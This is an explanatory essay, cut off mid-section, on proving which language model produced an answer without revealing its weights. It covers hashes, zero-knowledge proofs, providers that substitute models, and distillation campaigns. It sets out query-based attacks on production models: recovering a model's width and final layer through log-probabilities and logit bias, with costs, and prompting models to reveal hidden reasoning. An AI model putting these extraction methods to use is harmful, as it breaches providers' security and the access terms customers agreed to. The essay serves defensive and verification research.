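# Proving which model produced an output while keeping its weights secret

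## What has to be proved and what has to stay secret

Verifiable inference, also called provable inference, is the problem of showing that a particular artificial intelligence model produced a particular output. A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, usually runs on computers that belong to a company, the provider, and people use it over the internet. The verifier is whoever wants to check where an answer came from, such as a customer, an auditor, a regulator or another state. The most direct check would be to give the verifier the model to run, but the model's owner often cannot risk revealing its weights. These are the numbers that training sets and that, together with the architecture, determine what the model computes. Many companies treat them as their most valuable secret. Researchers have therefore worked on evidence that doesn't require disclosing the weights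 to the verifier: statistical tests on the answers, repeat runs by someone who already holds the model, signed statements from special hardware, and mathematical proofs.

Suppose a customer wants answers from Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone may download, but has no machine that can run it. The customer buys access through OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many competing providers. OpenRouter handles roughly 25 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, according to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). The customer picks a model by name, pays the price attached to that name, and receives text.

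A dishonest provider could answer one request in ten with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, and bill all ten at the advertised rate. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for auditing such services, calls this partial substitution and notes that no single response reveals it, since the older model also writes competent text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that large models are expensive to serve and customers want fast replies, which gives providers a reason to substitute a smaller or more coarsely rounded copy that is cheaper and faster to run.

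Some sellers do appear to cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to resell official models without regional restrictions, and found evidence consistent with deceptive model claims at some of their endpoints. Three services are too few to estimate how common this is across the market, and the evidence comes from matching behavioural fingerprints, which is weaker than directly observing a seller substitute one model for another.

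### What happens when a model answers

Inference is the running of a trained model on an input. The provider's software splits the prompt into tokens, turns them into numbers, and combines these with the weights through a long sequence of matrix multiplications and other steps. The order and layout of those steps are the architecture. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

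The sequence ends with a score for every token that could come next. A sampling rule turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the process starts again with that token added to the text. The most common parameter in the rule is a temperature *T*, which gives a token with score *s* the probability e^(*s*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If only three tokens are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At temperature 0.5 they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the text becomes more predictable although the weights have not changed.

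Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, along with the text. In this example they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 at temperature 1. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the raw scores, so a customer who receives them sees numbers from the last step of the model's computation, while a customer who receives only text sees the result of a random draw from the probabilities.

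### The parts of the claim

The statement "Qwen3.8-27B wrote this" makes at least five claims, because a provider can change several things while keeping the same model name on the invoice. Most of the changes below come from a list of common ways to cheat in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving the responses of commercial services.

| Part of the claim | What a provider can change without the customer seeing it |
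|---|---|
| Which weights | Run an older, smaller or distilled model (one trained on another model's outputs), or skip some layers |
| Which number format | Round the weights to fewer bits |
| Which prompt | Swap the hidden instructions, drop the early part of a long conversation, or lower the reasoning effort |
| Which sampling rule | Change the temperature, or accept a small model's draft tokens without checking them |
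| Which output | Return a stored answer to an earlier, similar request |

The number format matters because large models take up so much memory. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400.7 billion weights, which fill about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 200 at 4 bits. Rounding the weights this way, called quantization, gives a model that behaves much like the original but does not compute the same thing. Whether it should still go by the original's name is partly a matter of convention, and honest providers differ. *API-TAIL* sorted the OpenRouter endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and classed 17 as plain and honest. It set four apart because they served 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt (instructions the model reads before the customer's text) or ignored the customer's temperature setting. None of the four is necessarily fraudulent, so a verifier who wants to catch cheating has to decide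 beforehand which variations count as the same model.

The provider may also have good reason to hide its system prompt and the model's reasoning, the text that some models generate before the visible answer. Both affect the answer, so the provider has to prove, without revealing the prompt, that it fixed the prompt earlier and that the answer follows from that prompt and the customer's request.

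Because the model draws tokens at random, almost any text has some tiny chance of appearing, so proving that the model *could* have written an answer shows almost nothing. Song's design therefore fixes in advance both the sampling rule and the secret key that drives the random draws. The provider must then prove that the response follows from the request under that rule. The design also ties each proof to a fresh number that the client supplies, which prevents the replay of stored answers.

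Song's version of the full claim has two more features to look for when comparing schemes. First, it allows a stated fraction of the computation to fall outside the expected range, because computer arithmetic rounds slightly differently from machine to machine. Second, it concerns a record of the computation, which the provider must hold, and leaves open which chip did the work and when. That is enough for a customer, but not for an inspector who wants to know what a particular data centre is doing.

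### Fixing the weights in advance

Every version of the claim refers to a particular set of weights, so the prover has to identify them without disclosing them. A commitment does this with a short public value that fixes the weights, so that nobody can change them later without detection. The simplest kind is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 function turns the three letters "abc" into 64 characters beginning ba7816bf, and it turns an 800-gigabyte file of weights into 64 characters too. Changing a single weight gives an entirely different string. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash.

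Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its weights in January. In June an auditor visits the developer's offices, receives the weights file on a machine that never leaves the building, and computes the file's hash. The two hashes will match only if the file is unchanged since January. The public sees only the 64-character hash, from which nobody can work out the weights.

Many schemes use a Merkle tree so that the verifier can check one piece of a file without checking the whole file. The developer cuts the file into pieces, hashes each one, hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single value, the root, remains. To show that a piece belongs to the committed file, the developer discloses that piece and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. Eight pieces require three neighbouring hashes, and a million require twenty. Disclosing some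 of the values behind a commitment is called an opening.

A plain root is ideal for open weights. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving language model inference, uses one that anyone can recompute from the downloadable file. With secret weights, however, each opening of a plain root reveals the piece it opens, and anyone who obtains a suspected copy of the weights can hash it to confirm whether it is genuine. A hiding commitment prevents both by mixing random values with the weights, so that neither the public value nor its use in proofs reveals anything about the weights, within any limit the scheme states.

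A commitment does not by itself show that anybody used the weights. A provider could publish the hash of its best model, keep that file for the auditor's visit, and serve every customer from a cheaper model. The June check would succeed even though customers were being billed for a model they never used. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, compares AI models with proprietary operating systems, for which reproducible builds and a hash for each component are now the norm, and complains that no outsider can confirm that the AI system under inspection is the one they are using. AI services are harder to check because the customer receives only text, whereas a laptop owner has the software on disk and can hash it. Signing each answer would not help either, as Song observes, because the signature would come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

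The fixed weights must still be linked to each individual answer. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the provider first commits to a model, then proves for each response that this model produced it. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, does the second step with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A client downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once and then one proof per request, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

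### What an owner can lose

Losing "the model" can mean three quite different things, and much confusion about leaks comes from running them together.

The worst case is the loss of the exact weights. Whoever has them, together with the architecture, can run the model unmonitored and without paying, and can train it further for purposes the owner forbids. The owner cannot take the copy back. *Confidential Inference Systems* cites a report by the RAND research institute that defines five security levels for weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to hold off thieves ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states, and RAND recommends them for models with dangerous capabilities.

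An owner can also lose some of the parameters, or facts about the architecture. A competitor who recovers one layer cannot run the model, but learns something about how the owner built it and has less left to recover. *Confidential Inference Systems* treats the architecture as confidential, separately from the weights. Song's list of protected facts is longer: the number of layers and their width, whether the model uses only some of its weights for each token (a mixture of experts), the number format, the hidden prompts and the intermediate values of the computation. Some of these can leak even if the cryptography has no flaw. If a proof grows longer with every layer, its length reveals the number of layers, so Song requires that neither the size of a proof nor the time it takes depend on secrets.

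The third loss is of the model's behaviour. In distillation, a rival collects a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them, which gives it a similar product with different weights. Keeping the original weights secret doesn't prevent this, because the rival needs only the answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, notes that AI companies have accused rivals of distillation campaigns this year.

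A customer can distill a model from its answers whether or not they come with a proof, so a verification scheme should be judged by what it reveals beyond ordinary access. Song builds this baseline into the definition of secrecy, under which a person who holds the proofs may learn only what the service returns anyway, the commitment, some public upper limits on size, the provider's published refusal rules and a log of outages.

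### Who wants proof, and who wants secrecy

Customers want to know that they got the model they paid for. According to Anthropic's statement of November 2026, a routing service might secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might tamper with the stream of tokens between the model and the customer. The statement adds that judging by the output is unreliable, even when the responses are good. Customers of open-weight models could in principle run the model themselves and compare, but *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as infeasible for large models. Customers of closed models cannot do it at all.

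Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities or bias, have what Pogorelec calls the same problem in reverse, because they cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one now answering the public. A proof from the test and a proof from a customer's conversation, both checked against the same commitment, would show that the same model produced both outputs without revealing any weights. This would work only if someone also checks the customers' proofs, because verifying the test alone doesn't show which model was deployed.

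The substitute can also be more expensive than the claimed model. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on FlashProve, mentions the trick of quietly using a more expensive model to inflate a company's performance results. It also describes another kind of verifier, someone who hears that a strong cybersecurity model has examined some software for vulnerabilities and wants to know whether it really did.

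Governments could use these proofs to regulate AI companies and to verify treaties with other states. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that Anthropic suggests regulators could use it to ensure that only approved models are served, and to confirm that hardware is running inference, in support of rules that pace AI development. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that each party to an agreement restricting AI would have an incentive to cheat, so verification could make such a treaty feasible. David, who disclaims expertise, adds that the tools are not ready, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres until they are. Model owners would also be less willing to show their weights to states than to any other verifier.

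The first reason to keep weights secret is commercial. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) argues for hiding them because training a large model takes an enormous investment in computing, and the resulting weights are the core of a company's competitive advantage. Another reason is the danger of misuse, which is the motive behind RAND's upper security levels.

The choice of method also depends on whom the weights must be hidden from. *Confidential Inference Systems* distinguishes the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the service provider whose machines run the model, which can be separate organisations. The owner wants the weights and architecture hidden from the other two, and the user wants the prompts and answers hidden. The service provider wants to assure both that it cannot see what they want hidden. An owner might want to run its model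 in a cloud company's data centre, or on a customer's own premises, without sharing the model with its host. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights from the user but does little to hide them from whoever runs the model, because the party that produces the proof normally holds the weights. Hiding them from the machine's owner is the task of trusted execution environments, parts of a processor whose memory that owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

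### Three questions for any scheme

A verifier that relies on special hardware must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, as the page for the *AViD Workshop 2026* acknowledges. Song adds the vendor's root keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to leaks through physical side effects. Some methods based on repeated runs need at least one honest party among several who hold the model. Cryptographic proofs require trust in mathematical assumptions and in software. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve exists as a paper, a machine-checked protocol and running code, and that Anthropic does not promise that all three agree.

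Checks differ in what they reveal and to whom. A test on the outputs may need only answers from the provider, but *API-TAIL* requires the auditor to run the claimed model locally. This reveals nothing secret if the weights are public, but otherwise the provider must give the auditor all of its secret weights. Even a small proof can disclose a few numbers from inside the computation.

A verifier learns next to nothing about billions of weights from a few numbers, but disclosures accumulate over many checks. *Sable*'s main proof is not zero-knowledge, which is harmless for the open models it serves. If a provider used proofs of that kind on closed weights, about 20,000 of them would leak the weights. At one proof a second, that would take five and a half hours. A million checks is a realistic number, since at a thousand tokens per request, OpenRouter's traffic passes a million requests every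 three or four seconds.

Even a hiding commitment can be limited in how many requests it covers. *Sable* gives FlashProve's limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. Song proposes a commitment with no such limit.

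## What ordinary access already gives away

Song's definition of secrecy compares a scheme with what the service returns anyway, so judging a scheme requires knowing how much the service returns. Ordinary access means an account with the provider. The customer's program sends text to an API, the interface through which outside software reaches a hosted model, and receives text back, sometimes with log-probabilities. The customer can usually adjust a few settings. Researchers have used only this access to recover a tiny share of the weights of commercial models. Rival companies have been accused of using the same kind of access to copy the models' capabilities.

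### Recovering weights from answers

According to the history in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), in 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues first set out the general problem of extracting a model through queries, and showed that a moderate number of queries was enough to extract linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with high fidelity. Extracting a linear model takes only school algebra. Suppose a service estimates the price of a house as one number times its floor area, plus another times its age, plus a constant. Quotes for three suitably different houses give three equations, which can be solved for the three unknown numbers.

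Later researchers did the same for somewhat deeper networks, in one early case almost bit for bit. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain why none of these methods work on commercial language models. The methods adjust the inputs by tiny amounts, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. They also exploit ReLU, a simple function that turns negative numbers into zero, whereas language models use other functions and contain components, such as attention, that the methods cannot handle. Language models are also orders of magnitude larger, and the services return their scores with limited precision.

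Carlini's team therefore started at the other end of the model, with the last layer.

### Why the last layer shows through

Just before it scores the tokens, a language model holds a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's width. The final layer is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each hidden number. The model multiplies this table by the hidden state to get the scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, and GPT-4 had about 100,000 tokens. Because a few thousand numbers determine all the scores, the scores cannot all vary independently.

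A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four shows the effect. The rows of its final layer are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A prompt that produces the hidden numbers 2 and 1 gives the scores 2, 1, 3 and 1. Another that produces 0.5 and −1 gives 0.5, −1, −0.5 and 1.5. In both cases, the third score minus the first equals the first minus the fourth, with a difference of 1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second. The two differences match for every prompt because both equal the second hidden number. Log-probabilities preserve the differences between scores, so a customer who receives them can see the pattern without seeing the hidden state.

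For a real model, a standard calculation counts how many outputs are independent of one another, and that count is the width. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Once they had slightly more than 2,048 full sets of scores, every further set was a mixture of the earlier ones, apart from rounding error. The method came within one of the published width for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the nominal 768, and the team found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

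The same outputs also reveal the final layer, but not its exact weights. In the toy model, someone could double the first column of the table and halve the first hidden number, and every score would stay the same, so no query can be used to tell the two versions apart. The team therefore recovered the final layer only up to an unknown mixing of its columns, meaning that each recovered column may be a weighted sum of the true ones.

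### What the attack recovered from OpenAI

No commercial service returned scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, using a setting called logit bias. Customers could recover every score by combining the two features, or by using logit bias alone at about ten times the cost.

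The team tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The costs are what the queries cost in US dollars.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

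OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the team not to publish those of the two gpt-3.5 models. For the last three models, the team recovered only the width, to keep the weights secure, and estimated the price of recovering more. The team later deleted the data.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same leak at the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 and put the cost of doing so at under $1,000. They had no agreement to withhold the figure, which suggests that asking researchers for discretion may protect little when anyone who pays for API access can find the answer.

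A final layer 4,096 wide with a row for each of 100,000 tokens contains about 410 million weights, equal to about 0.1% of the 400.7 billion in Llama 4 Maverick. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than this layer, because the layers beneath it are nonlinear, and they knew of no immediate practical consequence of learning it. They suggested that the unknown mixing might one day be worked out, because providers usually store weights in 4 or 8 bits and only one of the infinitely many candidate tables should fit the rounded values. Finding that table is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works for every case, though particular cases could still be easy.

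OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the team reported the problem. Every remedy takes something away from customers. A provider can drop logit bias, refuse requests that combine it with log-probabilities, or add noise to the scores. It can also pad the final layer with extra columns and feed them random numbers, so that an attacker measures the wrong width. The team used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 wide. Finlayson's group would have preferred providers to leave the leak in place. The set of scores that a model can produce identifies it, so customers could use the leak to detect an unannounced update or a substituted model.

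The changes made the attack more expensive but did not remove the access it needs. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, OpenAI's Completions and Chat Completions APIs still let a customer find the log-probability of any token.

### How far the newer results reach

That 2025 paper also addresses the unknown mixing of the columns, which the earlier attacks left unresolved. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the final layer, so the possible hidden states lie on a sphere. The final layer stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, and every output of the model lies on that ellipse. Someone who could work out the ellipse's exact shape from the outputs would learn the rotation and stretching, which the earlier attacks could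 not determine.

Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64, and their estimates came very close to the true values. They consider it infeasible for a commercial model with known methods. The number of queries grows roughly with the cube of the width, and the time to fit the ellipse grows with its sixth power. A model 4,096 wide is 64 times as wide as theirs, so it would take at least 262,144 times as many queries and about 69 billion times as much computation. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) cites a faster fitting method, but even that would need several hundred million times as much computation as the small model did, and either method would recover only the final layer.

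The order in which a model ranks its tokens also constrains what its weights can be. Computing weights that fit the rankings is harder still, and the 2026 paper proves that the problem is NP-hard. Such proofs cover only the worst case and only the recovery of parameters. For both the ellipse and the rankings, it is not known whether someone could fake convincing outputs without the parameters.

Theorists have also studied what an attacker could learn about a model's probabilities, as opposed to its weights. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) reports a 2025 proof that extraction is efficient when the attacker sees the full list of probabilities after each prompt and the scores have the low-dimensional structure described above. Real services return only the top 5 or 20. The 2026 paper shows that if the API returns correctly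 scaled log-probabilities, the attacker's remaining uncertainty is the total probability of the omitted tokens. When the top 20 tokens account for 98% of the probability, for example, the attacker knows everything except how the model divides the last 2%. Truncation therefore protects little when one token is almost certain to come next, and more when many are plausible.

Log-probabilities can reveal more than weights. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 scores allowed better-than-chance predictions about input features that the question had not asked about, with as few as 100 data points. Finlayson's 2024 paper mentions earlier work that reconstructs hidden prompts from model outputs. A secret system prompt may therefore leak through the answers even if the provider's proofs reveal nothing about it.

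None of these results recovers any weight below the last layer of a commercial language model. The baseline for judging how much a verification scheme leaks is therefore close to zero, since queries reveal only the model's width, its final layer in unknown coordinates, and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A scheme that disclosed a few thousand weights from the middle of a model would reveal something customers cannot currently get through queries.

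### Copying the behaviour instead

Carlini and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether this kind of extraction threatened developers more than the distillation that ordinary access already allowed. Since then, developers' complaints have been overwhelmingly about distillation.

The simplest form of distillation is training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes others. The stronger model can invent practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts so that the weaker model learns from the grades. For grading, the rival needs very little text from the stronger model, perhaps only a score for each attempt.

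The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company said three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts concentrated on coding, using software tools and multi-step reasoning, which Anthropic regards as Claude's most distinctive abilities. When Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

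The totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so no single account need look unusual. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by the pattern across many accounts, which sent the same narrow requests tens of thousands of times, with coordinated timing and shared payment methods. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

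CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges amount to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It adds that even a third of that would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the data used for the stage of training in which DeepSeek's R1 model learned to imitate good solutions. The research group Epoch AI puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens, so a third of Lambert's estimate, between 50 and 133 billion tokens, would be only 8 to 21 times as much. The exchanges were also split very unequally between the three firms. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's own dataset, while MiniMax's would come to more than 120 billion.

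### The governments take it up

In February OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, Just Security reported. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

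The broadest claims came in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, the US agencies for signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal law enforcement. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three firms that Anthropic had accused. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their AI development.

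Parts of the advisory don't make sense. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. Moonshot allegedly distilled several models including GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so nobody had to evade access controls to use it. The campaigns may still have happened, but these mistakes are a good reason not to rely much on the agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development.

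China rejected the accusations. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called them groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she had not read the specific reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

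The Ministry of Commerce is right that distillation is ordinary practice. The accusers, Anthropic and the US agencies, also call it legitimate in itself. They object to the unauthorised access through false accounts and resellers, and to the breach of terms that forbid the use. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, objects to the word "theft" because the distiller downloads no weights or source code and the model remains a black box to it. It is therefore unclear which intellectual property anyone has stolen. Copyright, for instance, covers a developer's code, which distillation does not copy.

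Nobody outside the companies can check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic at least described its evidence, including IP addresses, payment details, and request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it published none of the underlying records. It also has a stake in the claim, since it supports export controls on chips and argues in the same statement that the campaigns strengthen the case for them.

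### Hidden reasoning under attack

Many services hide a model's reasoning, partly because that text is useful to rivals. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026), OpenAI describes a campaign to obtain this text. The company says the operators used ordinary requests to make its models reproduce the protected reasoning where the requester could read it, without breaking its encryption or entering a database.

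The activity began in the first week of July and stayed small until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI says it then shut the operation down. It has since fixed the flaw, which it says also exists in other companies' models. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and declined to share more, citing security. The flaw's existence is better supported than the attribution, because outside researchers independently reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August.

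Fixing such flaws may protect less than it appears to. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether a small model could learn from a stronger one without access to its reasoning. Their target was GPT-5.4 mini, which returns only an answer and a short summary. They had another model write plausible reasoning to fit these answers and summaries, then trained the small model on the result. Trained this way, a version of the open model Qwen with 7 billion weights scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a set of hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, compared with 19.7% when trained only on reasoning from a weak open model. A version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights scored 52.4% on 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 16.4% when trained only on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries.

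The Llama result probably overstates the benefit of distillation. The model that wrote the reasoning in that experiment had learned from DeepSeek's R1, so part of the gain may have come from R1. The Qwen comparison is cleaner because the model that wrote the reasoning there had learned only from the weak open model, so something beyond that model's own ability must account for the 12 points. Distillation can also hurt performance. The same Qwen model scored 71.2% on the mathematics problems before distillation and 61.0% after training on a stronger model's answers alone.

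*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to tailor the reconstruction to each target. On several benchmarks, its small models matched or outperformed models trained on the genuine hidden reasoning. If that holds at larger scale, distillation would take somewhat more effort when the reasoning is hidden, but hiding it would do little else to hinder a distiller.

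### How much capability passes across

These experiments use small models and school-style problems. Nobody has measured whether distillation gives a frontier laboratory a month's advantage or a year's. According to CNAS, a proper measurement would require training the same large model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the Chinese developers' starting models nor their data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

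Comparing finished models doesn't settle it either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because distillation copies coding skill more easily, or because Chinese companies spend their limited computing power on skills that sell. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders cannot distinguish the two explanations. It relies on indirect evidence: remarks by Chinese engineers, limited measurements by Epoch AI that found gains on specific benchmarks, and the argument that capable firms would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they went to so much trouble for nothing. The last point is somewhat persuasive, since MiniMax would hardly have redirected half its traffic within a day for data it considered worthless. But it shows only that the firms expected a benefit, not how large the benefit was.

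A copy's skill is also not simply related to how closely it matches the original's probabilities, so the 2026 paper on truncated log-probabilities evaluates the two separately. A provider that stops returning log-probabilities makes the original's probabilities harder to match but may do little to keep a copy from acquiring its skills.

### Why hiding the weights does not prevent this

If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges had come with a perfect zero-knowledge proof, the distillers would have had the same questions and answers to train on, and the proofs would have added nothing to that data.

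For each exchange, the proof establishes a statement of the form "the model fixed by this commitment, given this request, produced this answer". The verifier has to know the request and the answer to check it. A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who knows only the statement, and has never seen the weights, could use a special simulation to generate something that no feasible test distinguishes from the real proof. So whatever a distiller could compute from the answers and proofs together, it could also compute from the answers alone. The definition doesn't limit how much the answers themselves reveal, and the answers of any service worth paying for must reveal something about what its model can do.

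A verification scheme can still make distillation easier if it requires the provider to disclose more than it otherwise would. A method that checks answers using log-probabilities requires a provider that had stopped releasing them to start again. A verifier that recomputes the model's steps needs the hidden reasoning as well as the answer, because the answer depends on it. That may be acceptable when the verifier is a trusted auditor, but if any customer can be the verifier, the provider discloses the text that the July campaign was after.

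Verification can also interfere with defences against distillation. The US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for accounts they suspect of distillation, so that the stolen data is worth less. A provider cannot do this secretly if it has promised to prove that the named model produced every answer under a fixed prompt and sampling rule. It would have to refuse the suspect openly or include the alteration in the rules it committed to in advance. Anthropic is developing safeguards within the model that are meant to make its outputs less useful for distillation without harming honest customers. These would be compatible with verification as long as they apply to everyone and are part of the committed model.

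Proofs might even help the distiller. Laboratories that cannot buy access directly go through resellers, some of which appear to pass off cheaper models as the ones they advertise. The agencies report that Chinese companies already run elaborate quality checks to detect defensive tampering with the answers. A proof that a reseller could forward with each answer would replace much of that checking and assure the buyer that its training data came from the model it had paid for.

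## Testing the outputs or re-running the model

A customer who doubts a provider can first send requests through an ordinary account and examine the answers. If doubt remains, someone who holds the weights can repeat the provider's computation and compare the results. Neither method needs special chips or cryptographic proofs. Output tests reveal no more about the weights than ordinary access does, but they can only show that a service behaves like the named model. Re-running the model can check a single answer, but it requires a second party to hold the weights.

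### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the customer's question as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two sets of texts could have come from the same source. One set comes from the suspect service, and the other from a copy of the model that the tester trusts, such as downloaded weights running on the tester's own machine. Random sampling makes the two sets differ even when the service runs the model it claims to run, so the tester needs a measure of difference and a threshold.

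The measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service answers with "the blue car" and "a blue car". The two answers in each set agree in two positions. Across the sets, the four pairings agree in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The test adds the two averages within the sets and subtracts twice the average across them, which gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. Two sets from the same model give roughly zero. To set the threshold, the tester repeats the calculation many times on pairs of sets that both come from the trusted copy, and flags the service if its result is larger than 95% of those.

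In the main experiments, Gao's team prompted models with 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. With ten continuations per extract, the test had a median power (the share of trials in which it catches a real difference) of 77.4% against rounded and watermarked versions of five open models. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals. It caught every swap of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where it missed about a quarter.

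The team then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar, and 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. On the Wikipedia extracts, its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That doesn't prove Perplexity ran a different model, because its answers were less varied than the original's, which a lower temperature would also cause. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

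*Real Money, Fake Models* used the same test to check its fingerprinting results for eight model configurations sold by shadow APIs, and the two methods broadly agreed. The paper also warns against treating a pass as proof of a model's identity, because the test only compares answers to the prompts the tester sent.

### Asking for a random number

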